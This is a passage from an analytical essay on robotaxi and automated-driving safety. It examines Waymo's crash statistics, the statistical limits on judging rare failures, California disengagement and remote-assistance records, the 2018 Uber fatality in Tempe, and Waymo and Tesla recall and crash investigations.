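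This reply is a strong argument for a city deciding whether to admit Waymo, since residents are safer if there are fewer serious crashes of every kind. It is weaker as an argument about rare situations, because it works only for those that usually end in a crash when a car mishandles them. A car that drives past a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, and the car that passed the flares on Melrose Avenue hit nobody either, so a fleet could do both quite often and still have an excellent crash record.

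Waymo's method also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed to them. The exclusion is fair because police data don't list untouched vehicles as part of a crash either. But if a robotaxi stops in an awkward place and two other drivers collide while avoiding it, the comparison doesn't count that crash.

### The rule of three

A situation can also be too rare for its failures to have appeared yet. Suppose a car meets the same situation $n$ times and each time fails with probability $p$. If the encounters are independent, the chance that it never fails is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

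$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so after $n$ trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A situation that occurs once in 10 million miles will have come up about 27 times in Waymo's 271 million. If the cars handled it correctly every time, their true failure rate could still be as high as 3/27, or about 11%. The approximation becomes too rough for rarer situations, so the last row of the table uses the exact formula.

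| How often the situation occurs | Encounters in 271 million miles | Failure rate a clean record still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 miles | About 2,700 | 0.1% |
| Once in 1 million miles | About 270 | 1.1% |
| Once in 10 million miles | About 27 | 11% |
| Once in 100 million miles | About 3 | 63% |

These bounds are optimistic. The encounters aren't fully independent, since every car in the fleet runs similar software. And 27 successes in daylight would be weak evidence of how the cars would handle the same scene at night. Waymo also combines miles from all its software releases, because dividing them would leave too few crashes to analyse. If cars running the current release had driven 30 million miles, they would have met the situation only about three times.

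The totals do limit how much serious harm rare situations can be causing. The record contains about three serious-injury crashes, so a situation that happened 27 times can't have led to a serious injury every time. All the rare situations that Waymo's cars have met have therefore produced very few serious injuries. The cars may be handling them well, or they may be making mistakes that seldom hurt anyone. If they mishandled the situation that happened 27 times one time in ten, and one mistake in ten injured somebody, this would add about 0.3 injury crashes to a total of about 180, which is too few to notice.

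### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Deaths are so rare that the same problem arises even in ordinary driving. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a 2016 study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which concluded that automated cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety.

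The lower end of that range follows from the rule of three. The American death rate in 2024 was 1.19 per 100 million miles, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. A fleet would therefore need

$$\frac{3}{1.19 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 252 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. More demanding questions take more miles. The margin of error on a count of $N$ deaths is roughly $1.96/\sqrt{N}$ as a fraction of the count. Measuring a death rate to within 20% thus takes about 96 deaths, and at the American average those would occur over about 8 billion miles.

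Waymo has now driven more than 252 million miles. In early 2026, The Argument described two fatal crashes in which a Waymo car was present. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars at a traffic light and killed a passenger in another car. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then struck and killed the rider. Neither death was clearly Waymo's fault. A fair comparison with human drivers must still count both crashes, because the human statistics also include drivers who were not at fault.

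The Argument calculates that an average human-driven vehicle is involved in a fatal crash every 56 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in nearly five fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. Waymo had been in two when the article appeared. If it has been in no more since, its record looks better than average, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 14% of the time.

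Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years to drive 300 million miles at its pace then, 50,000 paid rides a week. At its pace in early 2026, it would need less than two years. Koopman still considers the evidence too thin. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, he said it will take a billion miles to judge Waymo's record on deaths. He added that most of Waymo's data so far comes from places with fairly good driving conditions. Waymo agrees on the narrower point that it has too few miles to report deaths separately.

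Researchers usually study serious injuries and airbag deployments instead of deaths, because they happen often enough to analyse. A fleet with far fewer of both will probably have fewer deaths. That inference would fail only if the fleet had an unusually lethal weakness that caused few lesser injuries, and Waymo's record so far shows no sign of one.

### Crashes by circumstance

Breaking crashes down by circumstance should reveal weak spots that a total hides. In 2024, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding matched automated cars' crashes with human drivers' crashes in similar circumstances. The automated cars did better in most situations, but their crashes were relatively more common at dawn or dusk and during turns.

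This kind of comparison starts from crashes and doesn't include how many miles the cars drove at dusk. Suppose human drivers have 95 crashes by day and five at dusk, and an automated car driving the same miles has 19 and two. The car has 80% fewer crashes by day and 60% fewer at dusk. Its ratio of dusk to daytime crashes is twice that of human drivers, although it is safer at both times. A relative excess of crashes in one condition can therefore show where an automated car improves least on human drivers, even if it is no worse than they are in any condition.

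Later data offer some reassurance about turns and leave dusk unresolved. Waymo's figures for crashes with an injury cover more than five times as many miles as it had driven by the end of 2024:

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
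| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

Many intersection crashes involve a turning vehicle, so a serious weakness in turning would be hard to reconcile with the first row. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. They had no mileage by time of day, so the difference may only mean that robotaxis do more of their driving at night. They also grouped dawn and dusk with daylight, so their figures don't separately show the hours that Abdel-Aty and Ding had singled out.

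Front-to-rear crashes have fallen least, and the IIHS study suggests this is because the Waymo is usually the vehicle hit from behind. In two-vehicle crashes of this type, another vehicle hit the Waymo in 13 and the Waymo hit the other vehicle in two. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in only ten of its 64 police-reportable crashes. Those ten are the most useful for studying how the driving system fails, but they are far too few to divide into fire scenes, odd obstacles and other rare situations.

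### The child in Santa Monica

All these comparisons use the average human driver, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Some critics prefer a stricter standard. Impact NYC claims that Waymo's cars have more crashes with a serious injury or death per mile than New York's for-hire drivers. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, calls the claim wrong. It is hard to believe, because Waymo has had only about one such crash every 90 million miles. For the claim to be true, the for-hire drivers would have to have fewer of these crashes per mile than the country as a whole has traffic deaths.

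Waymo analyses individual conflicts against a stricter standard of its own. It calculates what an unimpaired driver who was already looking at the danger would have done. The method is useful for rare events because it can be applied to a single one. Koopman expects the public to judge robotaxis one incident at a time too, whatever the statistics show.

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had stepped out from a blind spot near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Teoh and colleagues note that the child was nine years old and had minor injuries, and that the federal National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. The car braked from 17 mph and hit the child at under 6 mph, whereas Waymo's modelled driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The injuries would probably have been worse at 14 mph, but most pedestrians survive an impact at that speed, so reallyducksoup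 (2026), a personal blog that repeats these figures, overstates the risk when it says the child would probably have died.

The gap between 6 and 14 mph comes from a small difference in reaction time. A braking car loses speed according to $v^2 = v_0^2 - 2ad$, where $v_0$ is its initial speed, $a$ its deceleration and $d$ the distance over which it brakes. If both brake hard, at about 7 metres per second squared, the Waymo needed about 3.6 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6, and the modelled driver would have braked over only 1.3 metres to reach 14. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2.3-metre difference in about 0.3 seconds.

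Waymo's comparison therefore supports the claim that its car reacted well. It doesn't test whether the car should have been going 17 mph, because the modelled driver starts in the same situation. A careful driver might have slowed down on seeing a school and a place where a child could be hidden. Koopman lists failure to drive more cautiously near schools as a possible hot spot.

By the same formula, a car could have stopped within the 3.6 metres in which the Waymo braked if it had been travelling at $\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2}$, or about 16 mph. The Waymo would therefore have stopped in time if it had been going just over 1 mph slower when the child appeared at the same distance. The modelled driver, who reacted later, would have had to approach at about 10 mph to stop in time, or a little more because a slower car also covers less ground before the driver brakes.

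Braking quickly is a matter of competence, while slowing down for a child who may not be there is a matter of safety, because it gives up progress to reduce a risk. A car with fast reactions needs less of that caution than a person does. The arithmetic doesn't prove that 17 mph was careless, since a small change in timing might also have prevented the collision, and a driver can't slow down for every parked car. But a car can outperform an attentive human at the last moment and still have approached the school too fast.

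## What do disengagement and remote-assistance records show?

Crash records leave out the times when a human stepped in before any crash. In road tests, that human is usually a test driver behind the wheel, and California published a yearly count of these takeovers until 2026. In driverless service, it is a remote assistant who sends the car guidance from an office, and companies publish very little about how often their cars need this help.

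### California's disengagement reports

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving during testing. The legal definition, in *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, covered switches made when a failure of the automated technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. For a car with no driver, it covered any deactivation required for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

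Every company with a permit to test on public roads had to file a report each year. The report gave each car's monthly mileage and, for each disengagement, the type of road, whether a driver was on board, who started the handover and a plain-language description of the cause. Companies did not have to report driving under a deployment permit, which they need before they can charge for rides, so the reports cover cars under development and leave out Waymo's commercial service.

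The last report covers December 2024 to November 2025. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in that period, about twice the previous year's total, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' (DMV) *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Vehicles with no driver on board drove nearly half of those miles, 4.192 million, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

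The California DMV abolished the reports on 28 April 2026. Companies now report their mileage, hard braking during tests, driverless cars getting stuck in a traffic lane, and takeovers prompted by a system failure. Under the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reports on testing began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports on commercial services were due by 30 September.

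In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV said that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. It described the old rule as covering any deactivation of the automated mode, although the rule's wording was narrower. Since the DMV's description didn't match its own rule, companies probably also differed in what they counted. The Robot Report noted that each company decided for itself what counted as a disengagement.

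The new measure can also miss relevant takeovers, because a "system failure" is a malfunction that keeps the automated driving system from driving reliably. If a test car with every component working heads for a line of flares and the driver brakes, a company could reasonably decide that nothing malfunctioned and leave the event out. Such takeovers are among the most useful for finding out whether safe behaviour fails while driving skill remains.

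### What a takeover is evidence of

A disengagement occurs when the car's software detects that the car should not go on, or when the driver decides so. It marks a limit of the car's competence or of the driver's confidence in it, and only sometimes an averted crash. Between September 2014 and November 2015, test drivers took over from Google's cars in California 341 times. Google estimated that the car would otherwise have hit something in 13 of those cases, or about 4%, according to techyes' *Google's self-driving cars would've hit something 13 times if not for humans*, a copy of a 2016 news report. The figure is more than ten years old and is weak evidence about today's cars, but it shows that disengagements can far outnumber averted crashes.

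Estimates like this come from simulation. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company simulated what would have happened in takeovers if the driver had not intervened, and counted those that ended in contact. The count depends partly on how the simulation models other road users' reactions.

It also matters who started the handover, because a system that starts one has detected its own limit. When the driver starts it, the system usually hasn't detected the limit, or not soon enough, although a nervous driver may act before the system would have. Drivers started 86% of disengagements on average in 2022 and 2023, some of them "out of an abundance of caution", according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024). *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites one earlier sample in which drivers started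 about half and another in which they started 25%.

A handover started by the system is hard to explain as a priority error, since the car gave up progress when it reached its limit. A takeover by the driver fits all three explanations: the car may have lacked the skill, missed the warning, or detected it but prioritized the route. The takeover also prevents anyone from finding out whether the car would have stopped by itself a second later.

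### What caused the disengagements

The best-known analyses date from 2018. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) covers 5,328 disengagements by 144 cars over 1.1 million miles between 2014 and 2017. It attributes 64% of them to the machine-learning systems that perceive the surroundings and control the car. That figure combines failing to see a hazard with responding badly to it, so it can't show whether perception or response was weaker. *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (Favarò, Eurich and Nader, 2018) analyses what triggered disengagements and the average distance between failures. It treats every disengagement as a safety-critical failure, which is hard to justify if drivers sometimes take over only as a precaution.

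Zhang (2021) used a language model to sort the written descriptions. Drivers started more than 80% of the disengagements, but more than 75% came from errors in the car's perception, localization (working out where it is), planning or control. So most drivers were reacting to an error by the car.

*Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) is the largest recent analysis. It sorts 39,273 disengagements, nearly all from 2019 to 2022, into six causes. The most common, "operator takeover", records only that the driver acted, not why, so the last column shows the shares recalculated without it.

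| Cause | Share of all disengagements | Share without "operator takeover" |
|---|---|---|
| Operator takeover | 38.6% | – |
| Planning | 17.4% | 28.3% |
| Environment and other road users | 16.2% | 26.3% |
| Control | 15.9% | 26.0% |
| Perception | 9.7% | 15.8% |
| Hardware and software | 2.2% | 3.6% |

Excluding "operator takeover", faults in the car itself make up about 74%, close to Zhang's result. Planning faults outnumber perception faults, but a planning fault can be a car waiting indefinitely behind a parked van or one passing too close to a cyclist, so the larger count is weak evidence that these cars saw hazards and then chose badly. The scheme also has no category for prediction, so a car that misjudged where a pedestrian was going must appear under another heading. The U.S. Department of Transportation's six-part scheme has separate categories for prediction and localization.

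The companies' descriptions limit what any classification scheme can show. In 2022 and 2023, testers gave distinct descriptions in only 4% of reports, so researchers were mostly sorting stock phrases. The DMV also set no standard categories. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), researchers can't identify the underlying cause of a failure from the public data, though they could from the car's own logs.

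The totals also depend heavily on a few companies. Toyota's research institute, Apple and Mercedes-Benz account for 61% of the disengagements that Kohanpour and colleagues studied, and Waymo for 2.6%. The study's percentages are therefore a poor guide to the cars that now carry passengers without a driver, such as Waymo's.

### Why miles per disengagement can't rank companies

Dividing miles by disengagements gives a simple score, and campaigners and journalists have often used it to compare companies. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* did so with the 2025 figures:

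| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The California DMV warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies", so the table is not good evidence that Zoox's cars are three times as good as Waymo's. Suppose car A does most of its testing on easy streets and car B on hard ones, and B goes twice as far as A between disengagements on either kind of street. A could still go farther between disengagements overall, because more of its driving is on easy streets.

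| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy streets | 90,000 miles, 9 disengagements | 20,000 miles, 1 disengagement |
| Hard streets | 10,000 miles, 10 disengagements | 80,000 miles, 40 disengagements |
| Miles per disengagement overall | About 5,300 | About 2,400 |

Car B is the better car, but its score is less than half of A's. If each had driven 50,000 miles on each kind of street, B would have scored about 3,600 and A about 1,800. California's reports lack the detail needed for this correction, because they classify roads only by broad types such as "street" and "freeway", and "street" covers both quiet suburban roads and roads in the middle of San Francisco.

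As a company's cars improve, the streets covered by disengagement statistics can become harder on average. Once the cars manage a district well enough for paid service, their miles there come under a deployment permit and no longer count toward the statistics. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly, so its test miles are a small part of its driving and may well be unusually difficult.

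Companies also differ in when they want a driver to take over. One may tell its drivers to do so at the first doubt, and another may tell them to wait and see what the car does. The more cautious policy makes testing safer but leads to a worse disengagement rate. Because these rates were public, companies had a reason to prefer the less cautious policy.

Following a single company over time removes only some of these problems. The best rate in California fell from 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out that rates can fall merely because drivers come to trust the car. Nuro's rate worsened, from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Its software may have got worse or the company may have moved to harder streets, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

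### How remote assistance works

A car with no test driver may request help from a remote human when its software can't determine what to do. California's 2026 rules distinguish remote drivers, who do some or all of the driving in real time, from remote assistants, who give the car information, advice or a revised goal while it continues to drive itself.

At Waymo, the automated driving system sends a request to a remote assistant when it meets an ambiguous situation, even if it could confidently proceed. The assistant may check whether anyone is still in the car, answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving in the meantime and can reject the advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is more than 40 cars per assistant, so the assistants can't be driving the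 fleet or even watching it.

Other companies give their remote staff different powers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Aurora's remote staff can only advise its driverless trucks. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, according to Interiano (2026) in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*. May Mobility told the senator in a letter that its assistants can approve a choice that takes the car outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. In such a case a human, rather than the software, may be deciding whether progress justifies an exception to a rule.

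### How often humans help

Markey asked seven companies how often their cars use remote assistance, and all seven refused to say. His office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. Waymo wrote that the raw number of requests is "not material", because the car resolves the vast majority before an assistant replies, and that requests per mile have fallen. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but Waymo also gave no figure when Markey asked how often human input changed the car's plan.

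Waymo's staffing limits how often its remote assistants can help. With seventy people on duty at all times, they work 11,760 hours a week. In that week, the fleet makes about 400,000 trips and drives about 4 million miles. If every answer took 30 seconds and nobody was ever idle, the assistants could give about 1.4 million answers, or one every three miles. The real number must be lower, since assistants also wait for requests, and some of them deal with collisions and the police. But the published figures are as consistent with help once every ten miles as with help once every thousand.

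This affects how to read Waymo's crash record, which measures the car together with the remote assistants who advise it. In an invented example, a car meets 1,000 confusing scenes and would mishandle 200 of them without help. It requests help in 900, and the assistants give a bad answer in nine of those. It doesn't request help in the other 100, and it mishandles 20. The record then contains 29 mistakes instead of 200, and most of the reduction comes from the assistants.

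Remote assistants probably explain little of how Waymo's cars avoid crashes in ordinary traffic. They take seconds to answer, and Waymo says it doesn't design the requests to help avoid collisions in real time, so a remote human can't have done the braking that keeps its cars out of most intersection crashes. Assistants could matter much more at a closed road or a fire scene, where a car has time to stop and request help. But they can make mistakes, and one Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information. A city-wide power cut can also produce more requests than the staff can handle.

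Remote assistance replaces only part of a test driver's job. It can help when the car's software detects a situation it can't handle and requests help. A test driver can also take over when the software detects no problem, and drivers started most of the disengagements in the larger recent samples. Nobody at Waymo watches for that case, so a car that drives past flares without requesting help gets none until someone notices.

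California's new reports won't fully show how much remote assistants contribute. A stuck car counts as immobilized only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, whether in person or remotely. If an assistant's advice is enough to get a car out of a closed street, the company doesn't have to report an immobilization.

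## Why do automated cars hit unusual obstacles?

Disengagement reports rarely identify which stage of a car's software failed. Crash investigations and recall reports sometimes do, and a few are detailed enough for a reader to trace a failure from the sensors to the brakes.

### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental automated driving system, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by federal investigators at the NTSB, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

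| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane, with the traffic |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
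| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane, with the traffic |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Radar detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away, and the system tracked her until the crash, but it got her identity and, above all, her direction wrong. To estimate an object's velocity, software needs at least two positions that it assigns to the same object. Uber's software discarded the earlier positions whenever it changed the woman's label, so she appeared stationary after each change. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane, so it still didn't predict that she would walk into the car's path.

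Uber also hadn't programmed the system to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. The system could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, but it never labelled her as one.

This was an ordinary situation. Uber trained its test drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered them. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The software lacked an ability that city driving requires, so the first part of the crash was a competence failure, though a narrow one, because the car could otherwise drive the route.

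### The brakes Uber held back

The software detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. It had also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a crash required more than these limits allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over. It did not warn the driver when that second began.

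After the delay, the car would brake as hard as Uber allowed if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car struck the woman at 39 mph.

Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for nothing. Any automatic braking system faces this trade-off. If $p$ is the probability that a hazard is real, $H$ the harm from failing to brake for a real one and $F$ the harm from braking for a false one, the car should brake when

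$$pH > (1-p)F.$$

Suppressing the brakes for a second can be reasonable if a human will act in that second, because this makes $H$ smaller. In Tempe, the driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and attributed several contributing failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

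The one-second delay may have mattered less than the limit on how quickly braking could build up. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph and, judging from its logged speeds, was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Under the original limit, braking would have taken up to 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, so even without the delay the car would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With that setting and no delay, the car would have hit her at roughly 20 to 25 mph, a speed pedestrians are much more likely to survive.

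Uber had also set the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. It did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

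Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for jaywalking. In the simulation, the car recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. Either better prediction or a working emergency brake would probably have prevented her death.

The Uber car's two faults support different explanations. The car lost track of where the pedestrian was going, which was a lack of competence. In the last 1.2 seconds before impact, it had detected the coming collision and its brakes worked, but a rule against sudden braking took precedence. This was a priority error that Uber's engineers deliberately wrote into the software because they assumed somebody was watching the road.

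### A pickup truck, a pole and some gates

Waymo's cars have no test driver to take over. When Waymo decides that a fault is a safety defect, it must file a recall report with NHTSA, even if it has already fixed every car with a software update. These reports are short, and the five discussed here list no cause, but their descriptions of the defects are more helpful.

In December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards through Phoenix. The tow truck was in the central turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane beside it. A Waymo car came up behind and clipped the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither collision injured anyone.

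Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the fault to prediction. The wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned, so it didn't follow directly behind the tow truck, and the software may have wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Waymo doesn't report the predicted path, but the software might have predicted, for example, that the pickup would move in line behind the tow truck and leave the lane free.

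This is the clearest competence failure among the recalls. Nothing in the report suggests that the car predicted a collision and continued anyway. Waymo called the configuration "exceptionally rare", but every Waymo car on that road was running similar software, so one after another could hit the same towed truck.

The telephone pole is a harder case. In May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it drove into a wooden pole. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could occur only if four things were true:

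- the pole stood within the road, and the car's map showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface;
- the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score";
- the pole was in the car's intended path;
- there was nothing else near the pole that the car would avoid.

The car had detected the pole, since it couldn't score an object it hadn't registered. The score's name suggests that it estimates how much damage a collision would do. A car needs such an estimate because it shouldn't swerve into another lane to avoid a plastic bag. In the braking rule above, $p$ could have been close to 1, but $H$ was too small.

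A planner can rank damage far above delay and still hit a pole if a perception error leads it to expect trivial damage, so this isn't necessarily a priority error. In the planner's cost formula, the value entered for risk would then be wrong, though the weight on risk could be sensible. Waymo doesn't explain why the score was low. The software may have mistaken the pole for something soft, which would be a perception error, or identified it correctly and given it the wrong score, which would be a wrongly set cost. The Drive's *Waymo recalls robotaxis to give telephone poles a higher damage score* describes the repair as a change to the score, but Waymo's report mentions only an improved response to poles and corrected maps.

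The condition about the map may explain why the fault hadn't shown up earlier. Most poles stand behind a kerb, so a car that stays inside the kerb will miss them whatever damage score it gives them. In this alley, the poles stood at street level, inside painted yellow lines. Waymo's cars could have passed thousands of poles safely even if the scores were wrong. Similarly, in CoinRun, moving right worked as well as seeking the coin until somebody moved the coin. The parallel is only partial, because Waymo's report doesn't show that anything in the car had learned to rely on kerbs.

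Gates and chains caused more collisions than either of these. NHTSA asked Waymo about seven such collisions that occurred between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. None caused an injury. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the car detected the object or how it responded to the detection, which leaves open the central question of which step failed. A chain across a driveway is thin and easy to miss, while a car might detect a large gate but fail to treat it as something that blocks the way.

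The problem also recurred, with sixteen collisions over two years. Waymo had identified gates and chains as a weakness before NHTSA began its investigation, and was working on software updates. It reports that its November 2024 software release "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions, but doesn't say by how much.

### Floodwater and closed lanes

The 2026 recalls come closer to the question of priorities, because they concern places where a car could physically keep going but shouldn't.

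On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the incident in San Antonio. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that the car may slow but not stop when it detects such water on faster roads.

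The car reacted to the water, so failure to see it can't be the whole explanation. Depth is hard to judge from the surface, so the software may have put too low a probability on the water being impassable. It may have underestimated the harm of driving into it. Or it may have given a lot of weight to the danger of stopping, because a car that stops in a fast lane can be hit from behind. The problem was limited to faster roads, which fits the third explanation best, though higher speed also leaves less time to judge the depth. Only the second and third explanations concern how the car valued the outcomes, and in the third it would be weighing one safety risk against another. Waymo first responded by keeping its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

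The recall over freeway construction zones covers two groups of events. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo found that the cars had not recognised the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a neighbouring lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to the cars "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

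That explanation comes closer than anything else in these reports to explicitly describing a priority error. If it is right, a car may have crossed a line of cones to avoid another danger, such as a vehicle braking ahead, rather than to reach its destination sooner. But because Waymo wrote "and/or", we can't tell how many of the seven cars, if any, had recognised that the lane was closed. Waymo kept the same wording in a version of the report dated 2 July.

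The Phoenix events better fit the view that safety generalizes less well than competence. The cars missed the closure and kept driving competently, at speed, where they shouldn't have been. Reading a closure sign is also a driving skill, but a car can lack it and still make good progress.

The problem recurred between 1 October and 6 November, when eight Waymo cars entered freeway lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese account of the recall filings. Waymo restricted where its cars could operate on 6 November, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the California DMV then banned Waymo's cars from freeways, and that the company suspended freeway driving across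 the United States. None of the 11 events caused a collision.

Waymo issued a second recall at the same time, for cars that failed to stay stopped at a police officer's signal. It covered the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In May, a Waymo car had correctly stopped for an officer directing traffic by hand, but passing vehicles then hid the officer. Once the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove off without permission and hit another vehicle, which had come out from behind the traffic blocking the Waymo's view.

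The car recognised the officer's hand signal and stopped, but Tiền Phong reports that its software didn't keep the instruction in force while the officer was out of sight. Eight years earlier, Uber's system similarly discarded a pedestrian's past positions each time it reclassified her. Both systems lost information they had already received and still needed. The officer's case therefore isn't a clear priority error either. The car may have started moving because its planner no longer had an instruction to follow.

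### Crashes into parked emergency vehicles

Cars using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, have repeatedly hit stationary vehicles, including fire engines and police cars at the roadside. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021 after a series of crashes at emergency scenes, and had identified 16 by June 2022. Forward-collision warnings sounded just before impact in most of these crashes, and emergency braking activated in about half. The cars had therefore often detected the obstacle, but only at the last moment.

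By the time NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had widened well beyond emergency vehicles. Investigators had reviewed 956 reported crashes and found 467 relevant. In 211 of those, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive, given how much of the driving it took over.

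The NTSB similarly found that the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation were among the probable causes of two earlier crashes involving driver assistance. One was in Williston, Florida, in 2016, and the other was in Culver City, California, in 2018, where a Tesla ran into a parked fire engine. People are poor at watching for rare failures, and they get worse as failures become rarer.

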